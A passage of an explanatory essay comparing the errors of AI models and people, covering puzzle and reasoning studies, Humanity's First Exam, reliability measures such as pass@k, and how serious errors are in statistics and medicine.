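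A gap in accuracy could explain part of this. In the silhouette test, people averaged 75% and the classifiers 54%, which limits kappa between them to about 0.56, while two people with similar scores face no such limit. Klein and colleagues raised this objection and then re-analysed a larger follow-up with 52 models. People were still more consistent with one another than any model was with people, so the main finding held. The ranking of the models was much less certain, because every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours' intervals.

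Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, compared people and classifiers whose accuracies were closer. Three sets of human labels for small photographs were 82% to 83% accurate, and thirteen classifiers trained on human labels scored between 84.5% and 90%. The training labels included the labellers' mistakes, so the classifiers could have learned human errors, but their mistakes still resembled those of other classifiers more than those of people. This was still true when Liu and colleagues trained the classifiers on different people's labels or changed the architecture.

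### Errors on abstract puzzles

Image classifiers are a poor guide to language models, which learn from human writing and can reason at length before they answer. The most detailed comparison of such models with people is *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, November 2026). It uses puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, filling in the answer cell by cell.

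Because there are no options to choose from, a wrong answer can reveal a lot about how the solver went wrong. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. People's most common wrong answer was to make the rightmost shape red. That rule fits the first two examples but not the third, so these people seem to have settled on a simple rule without checking it against every example.

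LeGris and colleagues compared answers from an existing dataset of more than 1,700 people with answers from two reasoning models with public weights, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Each model attempted each of 400 puzzles ten times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. To analyse an error, the researchers took a short program that solves the puzzle correctly and had a language model propose small edits to it. They kept an edited program only if it produced exactly the same wrong grid as the person or model. They found such a program for about half of the human errors and for 51% to 63% of the model errors, depending on the model and effort level.

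LeGris and colleagues ranked the 400 puzzles by success rate for people and for each model setting, then compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.30 to 0.34 between people and each model setting, and 0.49 to 0.82 between model settings.

The models' success rates therefore correlated more strongly with one another than with people's, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Three of the four settings are the same model with different amounts of reasoning, which presumably explains some of the high correlations. The comparison also doesn't include a correlation between two groups of people. Even that correlation would be below 1, because success rates based on a limited number of people are noisy. People and models clearly differ in which puzzles they find hard, but without a human-to-human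 figure, we cannot tell how far a correlation of 0.3 falls below ordinary human agreement.

The kinds of error were much more alike. Both people and models tended to use rules that were simpler than the correct one, fitted only some of the examples, or depended on the wrong feature of the grid, as with the rightmost shape. LeGris and colleagues then trained statistical classifiers to tell from the edited programs whether a person or a model had made an error. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen model error a higher "model" score than a randomly chosen human error. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

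| Model setting | Accuracy | How much simpler the error programs were | Errors from using the wrong feature | AUC, model or human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9% | 63.7% | 0.58–0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 18.6% | 61.6% | 0.57–0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 23.3% | 49.1% | 0.68–0.77 (with low) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 29.3% | 42.6% | 0.68–0.77 (with medium) |

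(The third column gives how much shorter the programs behind errors were than control programs built in the same way from correct answers. The AUC ranges cover three types of classifier.)

People solved 59.9% of the puzzles on a single attempt. The classifiers reliably distinguished human errors from those of the two settings that did worse than people, but were not reliably above chance for the two that did better. More reasoning made GPT-OSS-120B more accurate and made its remaining errors harder to tell from human ones.

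This similarity has several qualifications. The researchers kept only human mistakes that probably reflected a wrong idea about the rule, which removed most careless slips in filling in the grid, and those slips might have been distinctively human. The comparison also leaves out errors that no edited program could reproduce, which may well have been the strangest ones. Finally, all the comparisons of error types use just 56 puzzles, on which people and all four model settings each made at least one error. A puzzle that models always fail and people nearly always solve is included only if at least one person got it wrong.

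The classifiers also used a coarse description of each program, mainly counts of its operations. Even so, there were some small differences between human and model errors. Edits that added arithmetic, such as doubling a number, appeared in about 5% of human errors and 10% to 16% of errors from each model setting. Human errors more often involved skipping a single drawing or colouring step. A finer description might separate the two groups better. An AUC of 0.6 on 56 puzzles shows that the errors are hard to tell apart by this method, but it doesn't show that they are the same.

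### Do stronger models make more human errors?

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, June 2026, revised October) seems at first to show far more similarity between model and human errors than the puzzle study did. Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems about everyday events. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The official answer is colder, because the soup is not on the stove. People averaged 71% on the whole test.

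Studdiford and Lupyan grouped the problems into 11 categories with two formats each. Across these 22 groups, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly Google's gemma-4-12b favoured the right answer. People and the model both did well when an event had its usual result and worse when a small change prevented it. Both also did worse on compass directions when the problems were about nearby paintings than when they were about distant cities.

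The 0.89 comes from the one model, out of 46, that best fitted the human data. More importantly, it is a correlation between group averages. A person and a model could both score 60% on compass directions and 90% on spilled drinks while missing entirely different questions within each group. On another set of problems that differed only in the object, the correlation between the model and people across individual problems was 0.40, not far above the 0.30 to 0.34 for ARC puzzles. The studies' tasks and measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but much of the apparent conflict comes from averaging scores within groups.

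Some of the agreement is nonetheless very specific. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people answered that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% gave that answer when the coffee was replaced with stew. The language models were also sensitive to such changes, and gemma-4-12b was even more sensitive than people. People's wrong answers were not random. When Studdiford and Lupyan asked a second group of 70 people some questions twice, missing a question the first time raised the odds of missing it again almost fourfold. The stew answers may not be errors, though, since a reader might reasonably assume that the story mentions the stove because someone is heating the stew.

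Models that were better at the task resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above the human average. Both were less aligned with human responses than weaker models were. Studdiford and Lupyan attribute this to the best models avoiding mistakes that people often make.

An earlier study, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), suggests the opposite. It tested 38 models on 383 logic problems designed to provoke fallacies. A typical problem of this kind has two premises. The first is that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. The second is that Sally has a king. In an earlier experiment, 60% of people concluded that Mary has an ace. This does not follow, because Sally could have a king even if the second alternative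 is true.

Richardson and colleagues counted an error as human-like if a psychological theory predicted that people would make it. Models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, tended to have a larger share of human-like errors among their mistakes (rank correlation 0.36). The share of correct answers averaged 41% and was unrelated to the ratings. Reversing the order of the premises, which makes no logical difference but affects people's answers, also turned many of the models' fallacies into correct answers.

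The two studies can be reconciled because they measure different things. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, each with one tempting wrong answer, people make 30 errors and choose the tempting answer every time. A weak model makes 40 errors, choosing the tempting answer in 20 and some other wrong answer in the rest. A strong model makes ten errors and chooses the tempting answer in eight. The share of errors that are human-like rises from 50% to 80%, the same direction of change that Richardson and colleagues found. But the strong model avoids most of the mistakes that people make, so its results match theirs less closely, as Studdiford and Lupyan found. The puzzle study is consistent with this explanation, since the more accurate settings produced more human-like errors, but the puzzles that were hard for the model still differed from those that were hard for people.

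The evidence for the rising share of human-like errors is fairly weak, though. A correlation of 0.36 leaves most of the variation between models unexplained. No people took the 383 problems, so the models' errors were compared with a theory of human error rather than with human answers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and those that could reason at length were limited in how much they could do so. Newer models may make few errors on these problems, and it is unknown what share of those errors would be human-like.

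### Different places, similar kinds

The evidence that models and people make sharply different errors is stronger for which questions they get wrong than for what kinds of errors they make. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives an example from Japanese quizzes, where systems based on language models have answered over 90% of competition questions correctly, far more than people do. Yet GPT-4o often failed on a question that 67% of people got right.

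When a model chooses a wrong answer, it is often one that people would choose. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) used 3,202 four-option questions from school subjects, each answered by at least 50 students. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most popular wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 33% for a random choice among the wrong options.

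Whether 59% is high depends on how often individual students who answer wrongly pick the most popular wrong answer. Liu and colleagues illustrate their scoring method with a question on which 30% of students choose one wrong option, 20% another and 15% the last. On such a question, a randomly chosen student who is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer 46% of the time (30 out of 65). If typical questions are like this, the models' errors were at least as likely as an individual student's to match the most popular wrong answer.

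How closely the model's errors resembled students' errors also depended on how the researchers obtained its answers. The higher figures come from showing the model all four options and having it pick a letter, as students do. When the researchers instead measured the probability the model assigned to the text of each option separately, the figure for the same questions fell to between 39% and 44%.

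Models and people can also share a general tendency but make different errors. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) included the Wason task, a puzzle about testing a rule. In one version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the A and the 7, but many people choose the A and the 4, which match the rule's wording. Like people, the language models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. But they made fewer matching errors and more often chose a card like the K, which cannot break the rule. Some of this difference disappeared under another scoring method, so it may not reflect a stable difference in reasoning.

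A manager deciding whether to rely on a model cannot assume that it will struggle with the same cases her staff find hard, even if its mistakes resemble theirs. Models also tend to get the same questions wrong as each other, which limits how useful a second model is as a check.

### What is known about experts

Almost none of this evidence is about experts. The participants were image labellers, students and members of the public, and most of the tasks required no training. Their errors may be a poor guide to those of a radiologist or a tax lawyer. Specialists have learned to avoid many common mistakes, so their remaining errors might be less similar to a model's. But they have also learned from much the same textbooks and papers as the models, which could lead both to make the same mistakes.

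*Edustories* (2026), one of the few direct comparisons, tested how well education experts and language models could predict the outcomes of real classroom cases. The experts' accuracies ranged from 57.3% to 64.2%. The best model, Qwen-3-30B, reached 58.0%, about level with the weaker experts, and the other models did clearly worse.

The experts and the models made different kinds of errors. Experts mostly erred by predicting short-term success in cases that had failed. They were good at recognising lasting success, which the best expert identified 84% of the time. Qwen-3-30B and the other models had trouble telling short-term from long-term success. A school that used the model to decide which interventions would last would have noticed this difference quickly, even though the model might have looked equivalent to one of the weaker experts based on the 58% alone.

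This comparison is at the class level, so it shows which outcomes the experts and models confused, but not how much their errors overlapped on individual cases. It also covers one subject in which even the experts were right less than two-thirds of the time, and Qwen-3-30B is a small model by late-2026 standards. Other comparisons with experts look at different aspects of error. For example, *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) measured the variability and size of errors in data analysis, and found that human experts did better on average and varied less.

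Better evidence is probably scarce largely because collecting it takes so much expert time. Klein and colleagues recommend 1,000 questions, which would take each expert 250 to 500 hours at the 15 to 30 minutes per question that the biology study mentioned earlier allowed. At least two experts would have to answer the same questions to produce a human kappa to compare with the model's. Studies usually give specialists only the questions in their own field, which further reduces the number of questions that any two experts both answer.

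A cheaper design would give several specialists in one narrow field the same 200 questions, chosen so that both they and the model score around 75%. At 15 minutes per question, each specialist would need 50 hours. Each kappa would have a margin of error of about ±0.15. That is precise enough to distinguish a model that tends to miss the same questions as the specialists from one whose errors are unrelated to theirs, provided the specialists agree well enough with one another.

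## Testing easy questions and repeated attempts

The best questions for comparing error patterns are ones that experts and models both get wrong fairly often. But a test made only of these leaves out the tasks that experts almost never get wrong, which make up most of their working day.

Suppose a specialist and a model both score 60% on a hard exam, but on routine questions the specialist is right 99.9% of the time and the model 97%. If 900 of every 1,000 questions at work are routine and the rest are as hard as the exam, the specialist will make about 41 errors and the model 67. Each makes 40 errors on the hard questions, so the difference comes from the routine ones, where the specialist makes about one error and the model makes 27. Humanity's Last Exam could not reveal this difference because it filtered out questions that models could answer.

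Finding rare errors also takes many questions. A model with an error rate of 1.5% has a 5% chance of answering 198 easy questions without a mistake. An evaluator needs about 3,000 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

### Counting repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Evaluators account for this with three measures. pass@1 is the share of questions a model answers correctly on a single attempt, often averaged over several runs. pass@k is the share it answers correctly at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it answers correctly in every one of k attempts.

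If a model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly and its attempts are independent, then in *k* attempts it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and every time with probability *p*^*k*. A test's score is the average over its questions, so it depends on how the errors are spread across questions. The table shows three models, each with a pass@1 of 97%.

| How the errors are spread | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
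|---|---|---|---|
| Every question fails 3% of the time | 97% | 100.0% | 88.5% |
| 12% of questions fail a quarter of the time, the rest never | 97% | 100.0% | 91.8% |
| 3% of questions always fail, the rest never | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The first model can get any question wrong, but taking the majority answer from three attempts cuts its error rate from 3% to about 0.3%. A company that has the model do the same task every day without checking will get a wrong result about once a month, and the errors will follow no pattern the company could use to predict them.

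Asking the third model again is useless, but one trial run shows whether it can do a given task, and the user can give the 3% it can't do to a person. Although both models have the same accuracy, this one is better for a fixed task that someone has tested in advance.

Neither a single trial run nor a majority vote reliably guards against the second model's errors. If it fails a task a quarter of the time, it will pass a single trial run three times out of four, and the majority answer from three attempts will still be wrong about 16% of the time.

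pass@k is most useful when it's cheap to recognise a right answer, as with a program that either passes its tests or doesn't. A user who has no such check and acts on the first answer should care more about pass@1 and pass^k.

### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark of simple questions that uses these measures. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Humanity's First Exam*, a title that plays on Humanity's Last Exam. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front have no steam. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

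*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes an exam of 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The models attempted each prompt six times, without web search or code execution. The main score, family pass^4, credits a family only if the model answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, a total of 16 correct answers.

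Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on one attempt and 92.4% on whole families. Faisal gives family scores of 80.5% for Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model. With only 136 families, a score of 92% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the order of models with similar scores is uncertain.

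Part of the drop comes from requiring 16 right answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent and equally likely on every prompt, its family score would have been 0.978^16, or about 70%. The highest possible family score at its accuracy is 97.8%, which it would reach if all its errors fell in a few families where it got every prompt wrong. The actual score of 92.4% is much closer to the upper figure, so the errors must be concentrated in a small number of families.

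Yet the top five models scored 100% on family pass@4, the exam's measure of whether a model can solve a family at least once. Their errors therefore most resemble the second row of the table, where a model fails a few questions some of the time. Kelly and colleagues treat pass@4 as the ceiling of a model's capability and attribute the gap between the two scores to unreliability. This can overstate capability when the answers are short, because a model can guess them. A model that can see there are about four mugs, and guesses at random between three, four and five, has an 80% chance of being right at least once in four attempts.

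Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the 544 prompts have pictures. Even allowing for that, a wrong answer was at least about twice as likely on a prompt with a picture as on one without. Letting models reason for longer also helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols. Someone who uses a model only for text can therefore expect fewer of these failures than the overall scores suggest.

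The scores may also differ for a model with tools, since the software around a model can greatly change its results. ARC Prize, which runs a set of interactive puzzles called ARC-AGI-3, measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its own harness (the software that connects a model to a task). The same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

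### How people did on the easy questions

Four people independently answered each seed question, and Faisal reports that at least three of the four answered each question in the final set correctly. They averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' 96% to 98%, although the models' scores also include the variants.

The human score is probably inflated by selection, like the validators' score on GPQA Diamond. Each question had four raters and at least three had to be right, so a question could only score 75% or 100%. An average of 90.8% means that on more than a third of the questions, one of the four raters was wrong. Those raters may have had a slip of attention or read an ambiguous question differently.

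A score for one attempt cannot be compared with a score that requires 16 right answers. If the raters' errors were independent, an average rater would get all 16 answers in a family right only 21% of the time. If each rater instead misunderstood certain families and was otherwise perfect, an average rater would do so 91% of the time. To find out whether people are more reliable than models, an evaluator would have to give the same people the variants and repeat the questions once they had forgotten their answers.

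Test-makers can't assume a task is easy for people, either. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten participants solved one of the benchmark's environments, but only six of twelve solved another.

### Choosing questions that models fail

Humanity's First Exam chose its questions partly because models failed them. A seed question qualified only if at least one answer was wrong when five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each attempted it four times. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple, that people could do it without special knowledge, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. Kelly and colleagues call the last criterion "shock value".

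A question needs only one wrong answer in 20 attempts to qualify, which is a fairly low bar. If each attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, the question would still qualify 46% of the time. But the filter removes questions that models always get right, which may be most of the simple questions people ask, so the exam can't show how often a model fails on everyday questions in general.

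Choosing questions because models fail them absurdly also makes models look worse compared with people. An exam of tasks that are easy for models and hard for experts would make people look oddly incompetent. It could ask them to name the capital and area of all 50 US states from memory in a few seconds. It could also include 43 puzzles from *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles. All three human judgments were wrong on each of these puzzles, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of them.

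The objection rules out using the exam to decide whether models or people are more capable. It is much weaker against the claim that leading models still fail, inconsistently, on simple tasks. The highest-scoring models were released after the five used to choose the questions, so their failures are not just the chance errors that got the questions selected. Employers also need the two exams for different reasons. They don't expect an accountant to recite the areas of the states, but they do rely on her to read a chart correctly every time.

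DeepMind plans to keep selecting questions in the same way when it updates the exam. It is running a public competition until 15 December, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

### Whether difficulty for people predicts model errors

The main earlier study of this problem is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024), which tested several generations of three model families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Models made more errors on questions that people considered harder, but they made some errors even on the easiest ones. The newer models were more accurate, but they were also more likely to give a plausible wrong answer instead of avoiding a question.

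Those models are long out of date, but later studies also find that difficulty for humans is a useful though imperfect guide to difficulty for models. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) used five types of puzzle, including mazes, Minesweeper and sudoku, and compared which puzzles within each type were relatively hard for people and for three models. The average correlations between people and the models were 0.59 to 0.72, almost the same as the 0.60 to 0.72 between pairs of models.

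The correlations between people and models are about twice as high as in the study of ARC puzzles. The type of puzzle may explain some of the difference. When the task is to place rooks on a chessboard or solve a sudoku, a larger or more constrained grid presumably makes the work harder for any solver, whereas an ARC puzzle depends on spotting an unfamiliar rule. On the rook puzzles, the correlations between people and models were all above 0.75, but on sudoku the correlation between people and GPT was only 0.17, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.58.

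Professional questions can show the same general trend. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested answers about the EU's AI Act and found a moderate correlation, with correctness tending to fall as an annotator's difficulty rating rose. Some failures were stylistic, such as answering "not necessarily" where the annotator wanted a clear no.

A model can do better on questions that people find easier and still fail many of the easiest ones. On the Dutch puzzles, the accuracy of Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, rose from 17.8% where all the human judgments were wrong to 46.8% where all of them were right, so it still failed on more than half of the puzzles that people found easiest.

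### Why abilities are uneven

One explanation is that models know some areas densely and others sparsely, and have to guess in between. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, works out what this would mean for users. Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The model knows the right answer at scattered points and interpolates between them. If it knows the answers at *a* and *b*, its expected squared error at a point *x* between them is

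(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*)

The error is zero at the known points and largest in the middle of the gap between them, where it is 2 for a gap of length 8 and 0.5 for a gap of length 2.

Gans illustrates the consequences with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the walk across is on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who can tolerate spans of up to 6 metres would wrongly conclude from the 5-metre average that the bridge is safe. When the known points are scattered at random, the gap around a randomly chosen task is on average twice as long as the average gap.

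Adding knowledge shortens every gap between supports but leaves the gaps uneven. With twice as many supports, the gaps become 1 and 4 metres, and the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Average performance can therefore improve steadily while a model remains much worse at some tasks than others. A user who could see the supports would do better by crossing only the short gaps, which is why Gans emphasizes whether users can tell where a model is reliable.

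The 5 and 6.8 metre figures differ only if a benchmark gives each gap equal weight. A benchmark that sampled tasks as users do would measure the 6.8 metres directly. The interpolating model also gives the same answer every time it is asked the same question, so it can explain why an AI model always fails some questions, but not why the AI model gets others right on some attempts and wrong on others. Most of the top models' failures in Humanity's First Exam were on questions they sometimes answered correctly.

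Another possibility is that training on advanced tasks teaches the underlying skills only as far as those tasks need them. In October 2026, Tsiokos tested this in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, using very small networks and a game simple enough to check every internal step. Each turn places four weights in five slots. The basic skill is to add up the weights in each slot. The advanced task is to predict the type of the next board, which depends only on the total in the first slot and on what happened on earlier boards.

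Tsiokos trained networks on the advanced task alone and then looked for the basic skill inside them. From a network's internal state, a simple classifier could recover the first slot's total 97% to 98% of the time, but the other slots' totals only 5% to 10%. The networks' average prediction error was tiny, but on specially constructed sequences of boards their probabilities were off by as much as 25 percentage points. Misread boards clustered where the first slot's total was close to a boundary between two types.

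Supplying the exact totals didn't fully solve the problem. When the networks received the totals in one format, they misread at most two of more than 24,000 boards, but with the same totals in another format they misread between 10 and 317. One more round of training on the advanced task also introduced errors into a component that had been adding perfectly.

If large models learn in the same way, a model could learn just enough counting or chart-reading to do well on its training problems, then fail when a question needs a little more. People usually learn in the opposite order, practicing arithmetic for years before studying any physics. But these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Tsiokos leaves open whether the result holds in larger systems. The paper also mentions Shu and Wei's explanation, in which abilities are uneven because training effort is divided unequally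 among them and because improving one affects others.

If sparse knowledge causes the failures, more examples of the failed tasks should help. If models instead learn basic skills only partially, developers may have to train those skills directly and check that later training does not damage them.

### Have the simple errors gone?

Some experienced users now think simple errors are no longer the main problem. Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, after using Claude Fable 5.2, that jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Mollick asked the model to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It produced a website covering 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors in a check aided by other AI systems. But the first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells.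 The model also wrote confident readings of the poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It could fix each problem within minutes, but it didn't notice any of them itself.

Two weeks later, the same model got at least one answer wrong in 26% of the families in Humanity's First Exam. Both observations can be true because Mollick's projects mostly involved writing, research and code, while the exam contains many visual questions that DeepMind chose because earlier models had failed them. Simple errors can be too rare for one user to notice in a few projects but common enough to matter to a company that processes thousands of images a day.

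A model can also do well on easy questions and still have poor judgment. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Humanity's First Exam, but *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a model that solves extremely hard problems and often misunderstands what the user wanted. The exam can't reveal this failure because every question has exact instructions and one right answer.

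## Measuring how serious the errors are

Accuracy counts every error equally, so a model loses as much credit for misdating a referral letter as for misplacing the decimal point in a drug dose. A model that makes fewer but more serious errors than an expert can therefore score higher and still do more harm.

To compare the two, an evaluator can give each type of error a cost and work out the expected loss, which is the average cost of errors per case. This means multiplying the probability *p* of each type of error by its cost *c* and adding up the results:

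expected loss = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + …

Suppose an expert is wrong in 10% of cases, and every error is minor, causing 1 unit of harm. The expert then causes an average of 0.10 units of harm per case. A model is wrong in 5% of cases. It makes minor errors in 4% of cases and severe errors, which cause 50 units of harm each, in 1%. Its average harm is 0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 0.54 units per case, more than five times the expert's, even though it makes half as many errors.

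This conclusion depends on how much worse a disaster is than a slip, and people may well disagree about that. If a disaster were only six times as bad as a slip, the model and the expert would have the same average loss, 0.10. An evaluator who can't settle on one figure can report this break-even ratio and let readers judge whether a real disaster would be worse than that. An average may also be the wrong measure for someone who could not survive a single disaster, such as a firm that one bad contract would bankrupt.

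The 1% rate is also hard to measure, because rare errors may not appear in a test. The model has a 37% chance of completing 100 cases without a disaster. If it did, its measured loss would be about 0.04, and it would look more than twice as safe as the expert.

### Twenty scripts for a statistics contest

In June 2026, Perrett and colleagues measured the size of a model's errors on a task that PhD-level statisticians had also done. The task came from a contest at the 2016 American Causal Inference Conference. Contestants had to estimate a treatment's effect from data in which treatment was not randomly assigned, so treated and untreated people might differ in other ways. The organisers took 58 background variables from a real study and simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effect in each of 7,700 datasets.

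Contestants never saw the datasets. They received a written description and submitted a single script, which the organisers ran on all 7,700 datasets. Nine entries came from teams of PhD-level statisticians. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI coding model, 20 separate times. They chose an OpenAI model to test the company's claim of PhD-level expertise.

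The main measure was the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. It is expressed in standard deviations of the outcome, a scale on which statisticians usually consider an effect of 0.8 large.

| Result | Scripts | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to run | 3 | none |
| Similar to middling expert entries | 8 | close to the experts' |
| Worse than most expert entries | 4 | not extreme |
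| Extreme errors | 5 | 3.07; 1,160; 2,573; 112 billion; 219 billion |

None of the scripts matched the best experts. The experts' errors were also much more uniform, with a standard deviation of 0.029 across their entries. The model's rate of extreme errors was five out of 20, or 25%, but with so few scripts the 95% interval is wide, from about 9% to 49%.

The eight good scripts all used grf, a free software package with a suitable method already implemented by statisticians. In the other nine scripts that ran, the model wrote its own version of a different method, which gives some people in the data more weight than others. The weight is *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is a person's estimated probability of receiving the treatment. The weight is 1 when *p* is 0.5, but about a million when *p* is 0.999999.

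The script with the largest error applied these weights to the wrong group, the people who had received the treatment, and set no upper limit on them. Two of the other home-made scripts replaced any probability above 0.99 with 0.99, which capped the weights at 99, and neither script is among the five worst. The lack of such a cap, which takes one line of code, may therefore explain much of the size of the largest error.

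The size of these errors is a poor guide to how much harm they do. A script that fails to run wastes a few minutes, and no statistician would publish an effect of 100 billion standard deviations. The four scripts with poor but plausible results might do more damage, because a user could believe them. Squaring also exaggerates isolated failures. If a script gave perfect answers on 7,699 datasets and missed by 19 trillion standard deviations on the last one, its score would still be about 219 billion. But the contest required scripts that would run unattended, and in an automated system an absurd number might go straight into the next calculation.

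The comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage. The nine teams chose to enter a contest in their own specialty, so they were probably better at this task than most people with a statistics PhD. They could also test and revise their scripts before submitting them. Perrett and colleagues do not say whether the model could run its code, and the three scripts that failed to run suggest that it did not run it. Running each script once on made-up data would have caught those three and probably most of the extreme errors.

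A related objection is that better prompts would have produced better scripts. Perrett and colleagues reply that the improvement would reflect the prompt writer's expertise. That is a good reply if the prompt tells the model which statistical method to use, but a weaker one if the prompt only tells the model to test its code. A user who could test scripts on data with a known effect could also ask for several and keep the best. If 40% of scripts are good, as in this study, four attempts would include at least one good script 87% of the time.

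The study covers one prompt and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, so its failure rates may not apply to current models. But the model's attempts at the same task ranged from a competitive analysis to nonsense, so one good trial run would not have reliably predicted the quality of the next.

### Harm in medical advice

Medicine has better evidence on severity, because researchers have rated models' and clinicians' advice on the same scale of harm. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 100 real questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. It lists 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated the harm that would result from wrongly taking or omitting each action. An error counts as severe only if all three called it severe.

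In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an immunotherapy infusion but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the reaction.

In the first version of the study, however, 77% of severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, rather than dangerous advice of this kind. An evaluator who checked only whether a model's recommendations were sound would have missed most of the severe errors.

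In the revised version, from mid-2026, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, depending on the model. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was safer than no advice. In the first version, GPQA Diamond scores correlated only moderately with safety, at 0.61, and accounted for about 37% of the variation in safety between models.

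The best models did less harm than physicians. In the first version of the paper, ten specialists in internal medicine answered 30 of the cases without AI. The best model scored 9.7 points higher than the physicians on a safety score that gives severe errors more weight, while the physicians beat the weakest models by 19.2 points. The revision added a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians, in which even those who could consult GPT-5.4 scored below many models without a physician.

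The scoring may favour the models somewhat. The program that grades the plans often marks an action as omitted if the plan implies it without stating it, and a busy physician is more likely than a model to leave obvious steps unstated. Wu and colleagues also caution that their harm rates do not estimate how often patients would be hurt in practice.

Wu and colleagues' revised score is close to an expected loss. It gives mild errors a weight of 1, moderate errors 8 and severe errors 24. If a disaster has a weight of 24, the expected loss of the model in the earlier example is 0.28 per case, still nearly three times the expert's. But they chose these weights because they produced stable rankings of the models. They had not measured how much worse a severe harm is for a patient than a mild one, so the score is better for ranking models than for deciding whether the risk of using one is acceptable.

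A study of real patients also found less potential harm from AI than from physicians. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 online consultations in the United States. Physician reviewers rated 2.8% of the AI system's recommendations as potentially harmful, compared with 4.6% of the treating physicians' decisions. The intervals overlap (1.4% to 5.2% and 2.9% to 7.3%), so the difference could be due to chance. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and the system's maker paid for the study.

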